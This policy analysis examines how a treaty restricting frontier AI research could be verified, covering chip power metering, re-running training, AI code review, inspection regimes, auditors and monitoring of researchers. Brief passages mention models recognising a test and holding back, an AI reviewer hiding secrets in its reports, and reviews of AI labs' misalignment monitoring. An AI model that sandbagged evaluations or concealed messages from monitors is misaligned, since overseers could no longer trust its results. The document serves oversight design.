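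Power measurements on Nvidia A100 chips showed that somebody could hide at least 41% of the machine's declared capacity. With much more information, including the ability to repeat the declared work under the same conditions, inspectors could lower the upper limit on hidden capacity to 5.9%. For 1,000 H100s, 41% would be about 10^24 FLOP a month, enough for a banned run. Even 5.9% would be 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, enough for about 150 typical innovations. Power metering is therefore more useful for recognising large-scale training than for proving that nothing else happened.

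### Bandwidth limits and network taps

Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical by limiting how fast data can leave each group of chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones to everything else. Chatbots could still send answers over the slow links, since each answer is only a few kilobytes of text. But a model with 70 billion weights, trained across several groups in the ordinary way, might have to send 140 gigabytes of updates at every step. A link of 0.4 megabytes a second could carry about 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, but would take four days to send one such set of updates.

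Limiting connection speeds between groups of chips could probably work with minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not need to see any code. But a group of 128 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in three months without using the slow links, so the treaty would need smaller groups or another check within each group. The same 128 chips could run a typical research experiment in about two hours. Better methods for training across slow connections would weaken the limit further, which is one reason *Article VIII* restricts that research.

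Network taps record traffic instead of limiting it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a 2026 design that would fingerprint everything entering or leaving a data centre, so inspectors could later check whether the owner had kept honest records. The design covers the answers a model sends to customers and leaves the checking to a separate system. Taps between the chips would reveal much more about training, but *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that a recent blueprint for verifying frontier training lists taps fast enough for that traffic as an open problem.

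Experts disagree about how soon any of this could be ready. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one tamper-resistant monitor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the broader class of such devices as still in an early design stage. Estimates collected by the UN Scientific Advisory Board range from tens of millions of dollars and two years to "total impossibility". Given that range, a government shouldn't write a treaty that depends on this hardware being ready by a certain date.

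Even a perfect sensor that showed a chip was training a model couldn't show whether the training used a permitted method or a new one. Scher acknowledges that most realistic definitions of restricted research would be hard to enforce from chip activity alone. Models also increasingly do their work while answering questions, so the difference between training and running a model may become less useful for deciding what to restrict.

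### Re-running declared training

Inspectors can check what the chips computed by repeating some of the work. The owner logs every job and saves copies of the model during training. Inspectors choose a segment at random, start from one saved copy, run the declared code on the declared data, and see whether they get the next copy. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a version for commercial fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model. This version allows small differences because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different machines.

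Repeating a small sample is enough to catch big lies. On a cluster of 1,000 H100s, a banned run of 10^24 FLOP uses about 281,000 of the month's 720,000 chip-hours, so if the owner logged it as something else, 39% of the log would be false. If a fraction f of the log is false and inspectors re-run n random chip-hours, their chance of finding a false one is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

Inspectors would need to re-run only six chip-hours of work for a 95% chance of finding a very large job. For the same chance of finding a typical research experiment, which uses 281 chip-hours, they would need to re-run about 7,700, or 1.1% of the month's computing. That is still practical, which makes re-running one of the few technical tools that might catch a small experiment on declared chips. The estimate is optimistic because many jobs run on several chips at once, and inspectors would have to re-run the work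 from all of those chips together.

The owner could also log the hidden experiment as idle time. Power meters would help detect this because an idle chip draws much less electricity than a busy one. Combining the two tools would be more effective than improving either alone, but inspectors would need a probe for each chip or small group of chips because a building's meter would not be precise enough.

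Re-running is much more intrusive than measuring power, because the inspectors' computers need the owner's code, data and model. A leak could give a rival some of the most valuable software in the world. Scher and Thiergart propose using a data centre that both sides trust, but they call this "a tall order". Some chips can already keep data encrypted while computing, but the UN board doubts that this would protect secrets against every state. Mathematical proofs could in principle confirm the work without revealing it, but proving every training step still takes a lot of computation.

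### Letting an AI read the code

A successful re-run shows that the owner ran the declared code, but that code might contain a forbidden invention, so someone also has to read it. Scher's first choice for declared organisations is an AI reviewer that reads their code, experiment logs and research documents, and reports only a finding, such as that a program contains a new training algorithm. Human inspectors would see more than the finding only if they had to investigate.

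Human inspectors could manage the volume if the reviewer made few errors. Suppose a laboratory's engineers and AI agents make 5,000 changes to its code each day. If the reviewer wrongly flags 0.1% of them, a small team could check the five false alarms a day. At 1%, inspectors would have 50 a day and would read a lot of innocent code. Nobody has published an error rate for this task, and the rate would depend partly on how clearly the law defined restricted research.

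Companies already use AI systems such as Claude Code Review to look for bugs, so adapting one for monitoring would be fairly cheap. Convincing outsiders would be harder, because they would have to know that the reviewer saw all the code, that the chips ran that same code, and that nobody had tricked the reviewer. A laboratory that supplied the reviewer could weaken it, while a foreign government's reviewer might hide secrets in its reports. Restricting each report to one of a few fixed answers would reduce the second risk by leaving little room for hidden information.

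Inspectors could also review every training run on large monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods. Scher considers this especially useful because it limits what a covert group can gain. The group might invent a better algorithm on a few hidden chips, but it couldn't use that algorithm to train a powerful model in a large monitored data centre. These reviews don't stop the research itself, and a state with a large hidden data centre could avoid them.

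Training data needs its own review, because better data can improve a model even if the algorithm stays the same. A treaty might, for example, limit the amount of AI-written text in the data. Inspectors would have to confirm what data a model was trained on, then decide whether that data was an illegal improvement. Scher says the methods for confirming the data need more research, and an illegal improvement may be hard even to define.

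The owner of a model that can do research can ask it to invent a new algorithm without training anything, so reviewers would have to check requests to AI models, the answers and any tools the models used. AI companies already scan conversations for dangerous uses and could easily add AI research to the list. But people could disguise their questions, and a capable model needs few chips to run, so a small unmonitored cluster might be enough to do the research.

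Scanning all requests is also the most intrusive tool here for ordinary people, because it affects everyone who uses a chatbot for medical advice or love letters, whereas reading a laboratory's code affects its employees. An automated scan is less invasive than a human reader, but users would still have to trust the government not to quietly add political topics to the list.

### Testing for unexplained gains

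Inspectors could look for the effects of a laboratory's research instead of reading the research itself. If a new model performs far better than its declared computing power and methods should allow, somebody may have broken the rules. This tool suits a weak agreement because inspectors need access to the model but not to the laboratory. They could start with existing tests, but would need to see models before release to catch a violation early.

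Suppose a laboratory declares a training run of 10^23 FLOP and the model performs as well as older ones that took 10^24. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given performance falls sixfold each year, so this gain would equal about fifteen months of normal progress. Under an effective research ban, such a gain would be suspicious. But the estimate is very uncertain, so the gain might only mean that the inspectors' prediction was wrong, and it would be a poor basis for a conviction. Scher treats such a result as a reason to investigate.

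High scores on capability tests are more informative than low ones, because a model that does badly may have recognised the test and held back, or may need better instructions. Scher suggests requiring new models to score below a set level on tests of AI research, and limiting computer code to 5% of their training data. He concedes that testers can't currently establish an upper limit on what a model can do. MIRI's *Summary* adds that AI capabilities are growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them, although a halt might let the evaluators catch up.

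Inspectors must also make sure they are testing the right model, because a laboratory could submit a weaker one and keep the better one for itself. Secure hardware could compare the tested model with the one in use, but this again raises the problem of building hardware that a state can't tamper with.

### Restricting chips to approved models

The most controlling option is to make chips run only models on an approved list. A blocklist of dangerous models would be less restrictive, but Scher thinks the difficulty of measuring capabilities favours an approved list. The chip would only need to check a model's identity, so it could reveal very little about what users were doing. But every new or modified model would need permission, including the thousands that universities and small companies make for harmless purposes.

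The closest precedent is digital rights management (DRM), which uses encryption to stop people copying films, music and software. Its record is poor. Encrypted DVDs went on sale in 1996, and by the end of 1999 programmers had released a free tool that decrypted them. Biddle, England and colleagues at Microsoft argued in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2003) that such protection would not stop piracy, because one person who breaks it can share the result with everyone else.

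Chips are easier to protect than films in one respect, because unlocking one chip frees only that chip unless the method is easy to repeat, whereas a pirated film works on any computer. But a government running a covert project would have far more money and skill than a film pirate, and could take its chips apart in private.

Whoever controls the list could also abuse the same lock, for example to shut down a rival's hospitals or armed forces. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of a monitoring system to enforce rules. That would protect countries from each other, but it would also let one uncooperative party delay the shutdown of a dangerous model that was already running.

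## Inspections and resident auditors

Several tools for monitoring chips need a person on site to clamp a probe to the right power cable, count the chips, and make sure the owner doesn't tamper with either. Inspectors can also ask for documents and open locked rooms, which no sensor can do. Governments and companies resist inspectors because a foreign official inside a laboratory may learn much more than whether the laboratory is obeying the rules.

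Treaties use managed access, rules that let inspectors check one fact while protecting unrelated secrets. How well it works depends on the kind of inspection.

| Form | Who triggers it | What inspectors may see | Protection for secrets | Consequence of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine visit | The inspectorate, on a schedule or at random | Declared equipment and records | Agreed measuring points, covers, confidential reports | Referral to the treaty's governing body |
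| Continuous presence | A law or treaty, permanently | Daily operations, or whatever leaves the gate | Confidentiality rules; inspectors may have to stay outside | The site may have to shut down |
| Challenge inspection | Another member state | A suspected site, declared or not | The host may cover equipment and log off computers | Breach of the treaty |
| Search warrant | Police or a regulator, usually with a judge's approval | Places and items named in the warrant | Limits in the warrant, separate handling of privileged files | Forced entry, fines or arrest |

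### Routine visits to declared sites

The IAEA runs the best-known system of routine visits. Countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and inspectors check the declarations much as an auditor checks a shop's stock:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

According to the IAEA's annual safeguards statements, its inspectors have recently spent about 14,000 days a year in the field. They cover more than 1,300 facilities and other locations on a budget of roughly €150 million, or about 11 days and €115,000 per location. Between visits, the agency monitors sites with over 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals that show whether anyone has opened a container, according to agency figures quoted by Scher and colleagues.

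Chips should be easier to count than plutonium. Plutonium powder sticks to the inside of machinery, and by 1994 a Japanese fuel plant at Tokai had built up about 70 kilograms this way, which inspectors could not measure accurately. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as enough for a bomb. Chips can be counted individually and have serial numbers. If a data centre started the year with 10,000, received 500 and scrapped 200, it should have 10,300. A count of 10,284 would mean that 16 were missing, enough for a cluster at the MIRI treaty's limit.

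Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, proposes a hardware inventory of this kind after comparing 24 of the agency's tools with possible AI equivalents. She rates its feasibility as low for now, because no international body has the power to demand one. She also argues the IAEA works because it cross-checks what a state declares against what inspectors collect and what analysts find in open sources. Cross-checking would help with research too, because a stock count can't track algorithms, which researchers can copy without anything going missing.

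Timing is a bigger problem for AI inspections than counting. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of separated plutonium within a month. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could finish a banned training run of 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days, so monthly visits could miss two complete runs unless logs or sensors covered the time between visits. Wasil and colleagues argue that inspectors can judge the size of a data centre by visiting it, but would probably need chips that log their own activity to detect an unauthorised training run.

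The missile treaties required narrower checks, which made secrets easier to protect. Under New START, each side could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. Inspectors counted the warheads on a chosen missile, and the host could cover each warhead to hide its design. This is a good example of managed access. An AI inspector could count chips in much the same way, or compare a model's hash with the declared one, but nobody can tell whether an algorithm is new without seeing it.

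A country that refuses a routine inspection faces political consequences, which can be weak. In August 2022 Russia told the United States that it was exempting its bases from New START inspections, which the two sides had already paused during the pandemic. The United States declared Russia in breach and later withheld some data and revoked Russian inspectors' visas, but the inspections never resumed.

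### Continuous presence

Inspectors stationed permanently at a site don't have to guess when to visit. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, each side could keep up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants. American inspectors lived at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors lived at Magna in Utah. Both groups could weigh, and in some cases x-ray, any departing vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile, but they could not enter the plant.

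That design protected secrets well because a missile is too large to leave a site unnoticed. It suits AI chips fairly well, but AI research badly. Scher and colleagues note that inspectors outside a data centre could measure its power, heat and network traffic. They think reasonable assurance would also require some combination of cameras, monitoring hardware and inspectors inside.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) bases two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant in the United States. They walk through the control room, read logs and watch maintenance. The NRC normally reassigns them within seven years so that they don't grow too close to the plant's owner.

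Resident inspectors can still miss a serious problem. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a steel liner about a centimetre thick still held in the high-pressure coolant. The corrosion had probably gone on for years, with inspectors on site. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had prepared an order to shut the plant for checks by the end of 2001, but let it run until mid-February. The agency's inspector general concluded that it had allowed the delay largely to save the owner money, so more inspectors would not necessarily have helped.

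In banking, resident examiners have also missed problems. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion on derivatives traded in London, although the main US regulator of national banks had about 65 examiners based at the bank. A Senate investigation in 2013 found that JPMorgan had withheld information about the trades and that the regulator had missed warning signs.

Better evidence suggests that close supervision does some good on average. The Federal Reserve pays extra attention to the largest few banks in each of its districts. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares banks that just make that group with similar banks in other districts that don't. The more closely watched banks held less risky loans and did not grow more slowly. This result may not carry over to AI research, because the bank supervisors knew which risks to look for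 and a loan book is easier to assess than a research programme.

Article VII of the MIRI draft treaty requires continuous verification at every declared chip cluster, by in-person inspectors, tamper-proof cameras or other means. If those methods can't provide enough assurance, the owner must switch the chips off, and inspectors must be able to confirm that they stay off. This rule would work well against owners who refuse inspection, because nobody has to prove a violation before the chips are switched off. Similarly, American meat producers cannot slaughter animals unless federal inspectors are on site.

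Resident inspectors at data centres would cost little compared with the chips. Keeping one inspector on duty around the clock takes about five full-time staff, so the 75 sites in Epoch AI's catalogue would need about 375 people. The treaty allows military and intelligence sites to use more automated monitoring and give foreign inspectors less access. Scher and colleagues think this would make the agreement easier to accept, but it would also make those sites the obvious place to put a secret project.

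*Article IX* allows auditors from the United States and China to work inside selected high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories. Scher ranks such auditors second only to AI code review for declared organisations. They would be much more intrusive than a guard in a data centre, because they would have to understand the research. An American company would have to let a Chinese expert watch its best engineers, or a Chinese company an American expert. Most qualified auditors would come from AI companies, and many would want to return to one.

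### Challenge inspections nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere on another member's territory, including undeclared sites, and the host has no right to refuse. No member has ever made such a demand.

The procedure is fast by diplomatic standards. The requesting state submits its evidence to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the inspections. The OPCW's 41-member executive council then has 12 hours to stop a request that it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Stopping it takes the votes of three-quarters of all members, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands, and can take up to 108 hours after the landing to let it into the site.

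In those five days the two sides negotiate what inspectors may see. The host can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, limit chemical tests to the substances the treaty controls, or let inspectors pick a sample of rooms at random. It can also log off its computers, which may be reasonable at a chemical plant but could hide almost all of the evidence in AI research. The convention also exempts people and private cars leaving the site from searches, so someone could carry out a hard drive in a pocket.

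Politics is a likely reason nobody has used the procedure. The council's vote can't explain it, since no request has ever reached the council. Demanding an inspection means publicly accusing another state of breaking the treaty, and it invites a retaliatory demand. The accuser may also have to reveal how it learned about the site. If the inspectors then find nothing, perhaps because the host used the five days to hide evidence, a guilty state can claim that they have cleared it.

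States usually have easier options than a challenge inspection. The US State Department has repeatedly accused Russia and Iran of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention without requesting one in either country. After the 2018 poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in England, Britain asked the OPCW to test samples from Salisbury, where the attack took place. The tests confirmed the nerve agent's identity without anyone having to enter a Russian laboratory.

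An inspection power might deter cheating even if it is never used. But deterrence is hard to accept as the full explanation for why it went unused, because in the Skripal case somebody had kept or made a banned nerve agent anyway.

The convention gives countries no right to refuse an inspection, but the 1998 US law that implements it lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security. When the Senate approved the convention, it also required a criminal search warrant if a site's owner does not consent. Any country that adopted similar rules could keep inspectors out of its most suspicious sites.

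The IAEA has a similar power, the special inspection. In February 1993 the agency demanded access to two sites at Yongbyon in North Korea, after intelligence and its own measurements suggested that the country had made more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency's board referred the case to the UN Security Council, which imposed no sanctions. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The demand worked as a means of detection, because the refusal showed that something was wrong, but it didn't get inspectors into the sites.

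### The AI treaty's version

The MIRI draft takes the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention and changes the numbers.

| Regime | Limit on inspections | Notice | Who can block one under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty, short-notice visits | 20 a year at first, later 15 and then 10 | At least 16 hours before arrival | Neither side |
| New START | 18 a year | At least 32 hours before arrival | Neither side |
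| IAEA access under the Additional Protocol | No fixed limit | 24 hours, or 2 hours if inspectors are already on site | Nobody, though a host may refuse in practice |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, challenge inspections | No fixed limit | At least 12 hours before arrival, then up to 108 hours | 31 of 41 council members |
| MIRI draft, challenge inspections | 20 a year on each party's territory | Access within 24 hours of the council's decision | Any council member |

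Under *Article X* of the draft, a party brings credible information to the executive council, which can approve an inspection only by consensus. The host then has 24 hours to grant access. During that time, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it, which closes the gap in the convention that could let hard drives be carried out. The inspected and requesting parties must both approve the inspectors, who may share only information relevant to the treaty.

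A day's notice is probably short enough to catch a large cluster, because nobody can remove 10,000 chips overnight with officials at the gate. It is much too long for code, which an owner can delete or encrypt in seconds. Nuclear inspectors have an advantage because uranium leaves traces. In 2003 Iran delayed sampling at the Kalaye Electric workshop for months and renovated the building, but inspectors still found enriched uranium in their swab samples. A deleted training algorithm leaves no similar physical trace, so inspectors would have to search backups and other companies' logs, and question staff about what they remember.

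The limit of 20 also means inspectors need good leads. If each tip had an independent 10% chance of pointing to a real violation that inspectors would recognise, 20 inspections would have an 88% chance of finding at least one. At 1% per tip, the chance falls to 18%. Parshall's figures show that finding a small cluster by random inspection would take far more than 20 visits.

The consensus rule is the worst part of the design. The council starts with two members, the United States and China. *Article X* requires the council's consensus for an inspection and has no exception for a member whose own site is under suspicion. If China suspected an American military data centre and asked for an inspection, the United States could block it unless the council's general voting rules made it abstain. China could do the same for its own sites. Inspections would work against France or a private company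 in Brazil, but not against the two states most able to build superintelligence in secret.

The accused can also obstruct an inspection by refusing to approve the inspectors. The treaty's technical body would keep lists of approved inspectors, which should prevent some disputes. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, however, a host can object to individuals on the standing list but can't remove anyone after it receives notice of an inspection.

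Scher and colleagues might reply that a veto would itself be evidence of cheating, as North Korea's refusal was. The United States and China would also run their own verification efforts, and the draft gives both countries all the information the technical body collects. But governments have legitimate reasons to keep foreigners out of military computing sites, so a veto would be only weak evidence of cheating. The other side would then have to either live with its suspicion or take much more dangerous action.

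The draft could require an accused member to abstain. With only two members, the accuser would then decide alone, roughly as under the missile treaties. Neither side needed the other's approval for each visit, and the annual limit prevented harassment. Since the AI draft already limits inspections to 20 a year, it could drop the vote for the two founding members. A larger council could copy the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (not yet in force), which requires 30 of 51 council members to approve an inspection, so no single state can block one.

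### Search warrants

A warrant targets a particular person, company or building. In a criminal case, investigators usually show their evidence to a judge, who decides whether it justifies a search and limits what they may seize. Scher thinks warrants would suit AI research because researchers tend to write down their ideas and results. He proposes approval by an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, to stop a government from protecting its own laboratories and to stop foreign officials from searching whatever they like.

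Documents proved very valuable in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere in the country. That September, an inspection team found papers in Baghdad describing Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. When the inspectors refused to give the papers back, Iraqi officials surrounded them in a car park for four days. The team kept the papers, but it was inspecting a defeated country and was backed by a threat of force. No AI inspector could expect such powers over the United States or China.

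Companies are easier to search. European Commission officials make surprise visits to firms suspected of fixing prices, and can copy emails and files. If a company claims that a document is confidential legal advice, the officials can put it in a sealed envelope until a court decides. This is a form of managed access. The Commission can fine a company that obstructs a search up to 1% of its turnover. In 2006 its officials sealed a room overnight at an office of the German energy company E.ON and found the seal broken in the morning. E.ON denied opening the door, but the Commission fined it €38 million, and the courts upheld the fine.

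An AI laboratory might prefer a fine to the loss of its best algorithm, so the penalty would have to exceed the value of the secret. Officials also can't force their way into data encrypted with a good password. In Britain, refusing a lawful demand for an encryption key can lead to two years in prison, or five in a national security case. For individuals, a search is also the most intrusive of the four kinds of inspection. It can cover a home, a phone and years of private messages, so a judge should require better evidence than one anonymous tip or a high electricity bill.

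### Do inspections change behaviour?

Arms control offers no comparison group, but some regulators have chosen workplaces or factories to inspect at random.

*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces in dangerous industries, which California's workplace safety agency had chosen at random for inspection, with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not inspected. Over the following years, injuries at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26% relative to the comparison group. The researchers found no sign of harm to jobs, sales or the companies' survival.

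This is strong evidence that a single visit, with the prospect of fines, can make ordinary businesses behave better at little cost. An AI company that breaks the rules through carelessness, for example because a team didn't know a project needed approval, might respond similarly. But few employers want their workers to get hurt, whereas a laboratory that had found a much better algorithm would have a powerful incentive to hide it.

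Inspectors' incentives matter too. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories have to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants, run with the regulator. About half the plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the others, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and a second team repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, these auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

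Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. The new rules made auditors 80% less likely to report a violating plant as compliant, and plants cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations in response.

This experiment is the most useful one for designing AI audits, because the White House accord has companies hire their own auditors. A regulator could instead assign the auditors and pay them from a levy on the industry. It could also have a second team repeat part of their work, for example by re-running a random segment of declared training. If that team rechecked one report in five and always recognised a false one, an auditor who falsified ten reports would have an 89% chance of getting caught. The second team couldn't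 check an auditor's opinion that a method isn't new in the same way. The experiment changed several rules at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors.

More visits don't necessarily help. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same group of economists studied 960 plants with the Gujarat regulator, including those in the audit experiment. Half received their normal inspections and the rest about twice as many, with the extra visits assigned at random. Inspectors found more violations, but compliance rose only slightly. The regulator had already been visiting the plants it suspected of the worst pollution, some of them perhaps ten times a year, while half of all plants got less than one visit. The economists estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

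Random visits are still useful because an inspectorate with full discretion can protect its friends or harass its critics, and because it can't target violators without some idea of who they are. A sensible AI inspectorate would base most visits on tips, power data or unexplained gains and choose the rest at random. The Gujarat regulator could see and smell smoke, but evidence of banned AI research will often be fainter, which makes good leads more valuable and harder to get.

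### What deeper access showed at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 is the closest thing to an inspection of AI research so far, though it was voluntary. It is useful because METR assessed related claims with different amounts of access.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. The three METR researchers relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report, which contained material missing from the public version. They thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Examples withheld from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence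 suggested. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed their review, but did neither.

A second team, from METR, had much more access. Over eleven weeks, its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on training compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about 140 working days, more than twelve times what the IAEA spends at an average location in a year.

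The extra access affected the judgement of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. Anthropic's public report put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

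Both reviews therefore agreed more with Anthropic's headline conclusion than with its reassuring details. The same had happened in May, when METR (2026) reviewed an earlier report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. METR's reviewers would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion based on that report alone. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". The reviewers accepted the conclusion because later evidence, including METR's own tests, showed that the model was not capable enough to automate research.

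Access at other companies has been useful too. *Bot Mutiny* reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system that monitors its AI agents. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its live systems, but METR had not verified this. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

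Even with more access, METR found that much of the confidential evidence on Anthropic's pace had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine it. The public has even less evidence because of the redactions, which Anthropic said were meant to keep the information from helping other AI developers. An inspectorate that accused a laboratory of banned research could face the same difficulty, since publishing its proof might reveal how to do the research.

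In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing, employee-like access, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison. METR shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and by its own account some of its people have strong social ties to the industry. Gyges argues that an accountant with such close ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic can also take away any authority METR has over it.

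The point about authority is hard to answer. METR's record on independence is better than Gyges allows. It took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models, and it published criticism that it knew could jeopardize its future access. It also disclosed that one member of the eleven-week team had declined a job offer from the company, and it had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Still, the Gujarat experiment is a good reason not to rely on auditors' integrity when the audited company decides who gets in.

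Partway through the eleven weeks, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR could report this but could not make the company continue the check. Inspectors enforcing a research ban would need a legal right to carry it out, because it is one of the few ways to learn whether a laboratory is using its computing power for the work it has declared.

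## Interviewing and monitoring researchers

To learn about an idea that exists only in a researcher's head, the authorities would have to question or watch the researcher.

The main argument for interviewing and monitoring researchers is that few people can advance the frontier of AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and think the critical group is in the hundreds. A large government could watch that many people closely. But Scher and colleagues warn that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware, and those researchers might not be on any watch list.

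The table lists the tools roughly in order of intrusiveness, from least to most.

| Tool | What it could reveal | What it would miss | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Past projects, contradictions between colleagues | A story that everyone has agreed on | An observer from the researcher's own country |
| Employment tracking | Experts who disappear or gather at an unlikely employer | Spare-time work, false job titles | Covering only people who have worked on or near restricted research |
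| Monitoring software | Code, files and messages on work devices | Personal devices, paper, conversation | Automated analysis before any human reads the data |
| Secured workplaces | Forbidden devices, unusual comings and goings | Ideas that people remember | Covering only high-risk organisations |
| Lie detection | Signs of stress, admissions | Liars who stay calm or have trained | Using a failed test only as a reason to investigate |
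| Sting operations | Willingness to join or supply a covert project | Projects that recruit only trusted people | Laws against entrapment |

### Interviews and job histories

Article IX of the MIRI draft treaty provides for American and Chinese officials to interview people who have worked on restricted research or now work close to it. Nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors already question staff at the sites they visit. An AI inspector could ask which experiments a researcher had run since the ban and who else took part, then check the answers against colleagues' answers and the laboratory's logs.

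Interviewing requires few staff. Fifty interviewers working in pairs could interview all 5,000 people twice a year if each pair saw two people a day for 200 days a year.

The researcher's home state could oversee the interview to protect the researcher from foreign officials who might bully them or try to recruit them as a spy. But a researcher who wanted to expose a secret state project would then have to do it in front of that state. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave weapons inspectors the right to interview Iraqis in private. By early March 2003 the inspectors had asked 38 people, and only 10 had accepted on the inspectors' terms. Iraq turned out to have no stockpiles of banned weapons, so refusing a private interview is poor evidence of guilt. An observer who could see the interview through a window but not hear it might be a reasonable compromise.

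Researchers may also refuse to answer because they fear prosecution. The authorities could promise not to use their answers against them in court. That would make some convictions harder, but finding a covert project matters more than convicting one of its engineers.

Article IX would also let officials monitor where these researchers work. If a dozen specialists in training algorithms left their jobs within a few months and none appeared at a new employer, an intelligence agency would want to know why. Most gaps in employment would have innocent explanations, such as illness, parenthood or an unannounced start-up. If 5% of the 5,000 researchers took a break each year, officials would have 250 gaps to explain. A government running a covert project could also give its scientists false university posts.

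Employment tracking requires very little information about each person, but it could keep people under watch for years because of work that was legal when they did it.

### Watching people at work

Scher ranks employee-monitoring software just behind resident auditors among the tools for declared organisations. Existing programs stop staff from copying confidential files, detect intruders and log activity in particular applications. Having outside inspectors oversee this software on researchers' devices would be new. Automated analysis could keep most of the data from human readers.

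The software could find a banned experiment that an engineer kept out of the official code but discussed in messages, though it would not detect work on a personal laptop. A typical innovation on Barnett's list takes about 281 hours on one H100, which would cost about $840 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. Many engineers could pay that out of their own pockets. Workplace monitoring would therefore leave a large gap unless companies that rent out chips also checked what their customers were doing.

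A stricter option is to make researchers work in secured rooms without personal devices, like those where governments handle classified material. Scher would add network monitoring and entry logs, methods that companies already use to catch employees secretly working a second job.

He seems right to rank these workplaces below every other tool for declared organisations. A secured room makes it harder to take out files, but a researcher can still remember an idea and test it elsewhere. Determined insiders can also remove files. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed that he had taken a large collection of classified documents from the US National Security Agency. Secured rooms also make work unpleasant, since nobody can work from home or keep a phone at their desk. Some of the best researchers would probably leave, possibly for a country outside the treaty.

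### Polygraphs and the problem of rare violators

A polygraph records physical responses such as heart rate while an examiner asks questions. The CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests for all personnel. Scher suggests using lie detection as an extra check on researchers and on officials likely to know about covert projects. Scher also suggests funding research into better methods.

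Suppose the authorities tested 70,000 people, about the number who attend the top AI conferences, and 10 of them had broken the ban. Suppose also that the test caught 90% of violators and wrongly flagged 1% of innocent people:

true alarms = 10 × 0.90 = 9

false alarms = 69,990 × 0.01 ≈ 700

chance that a flagged person is guilty = 9 / 709 ≈ 1.3%

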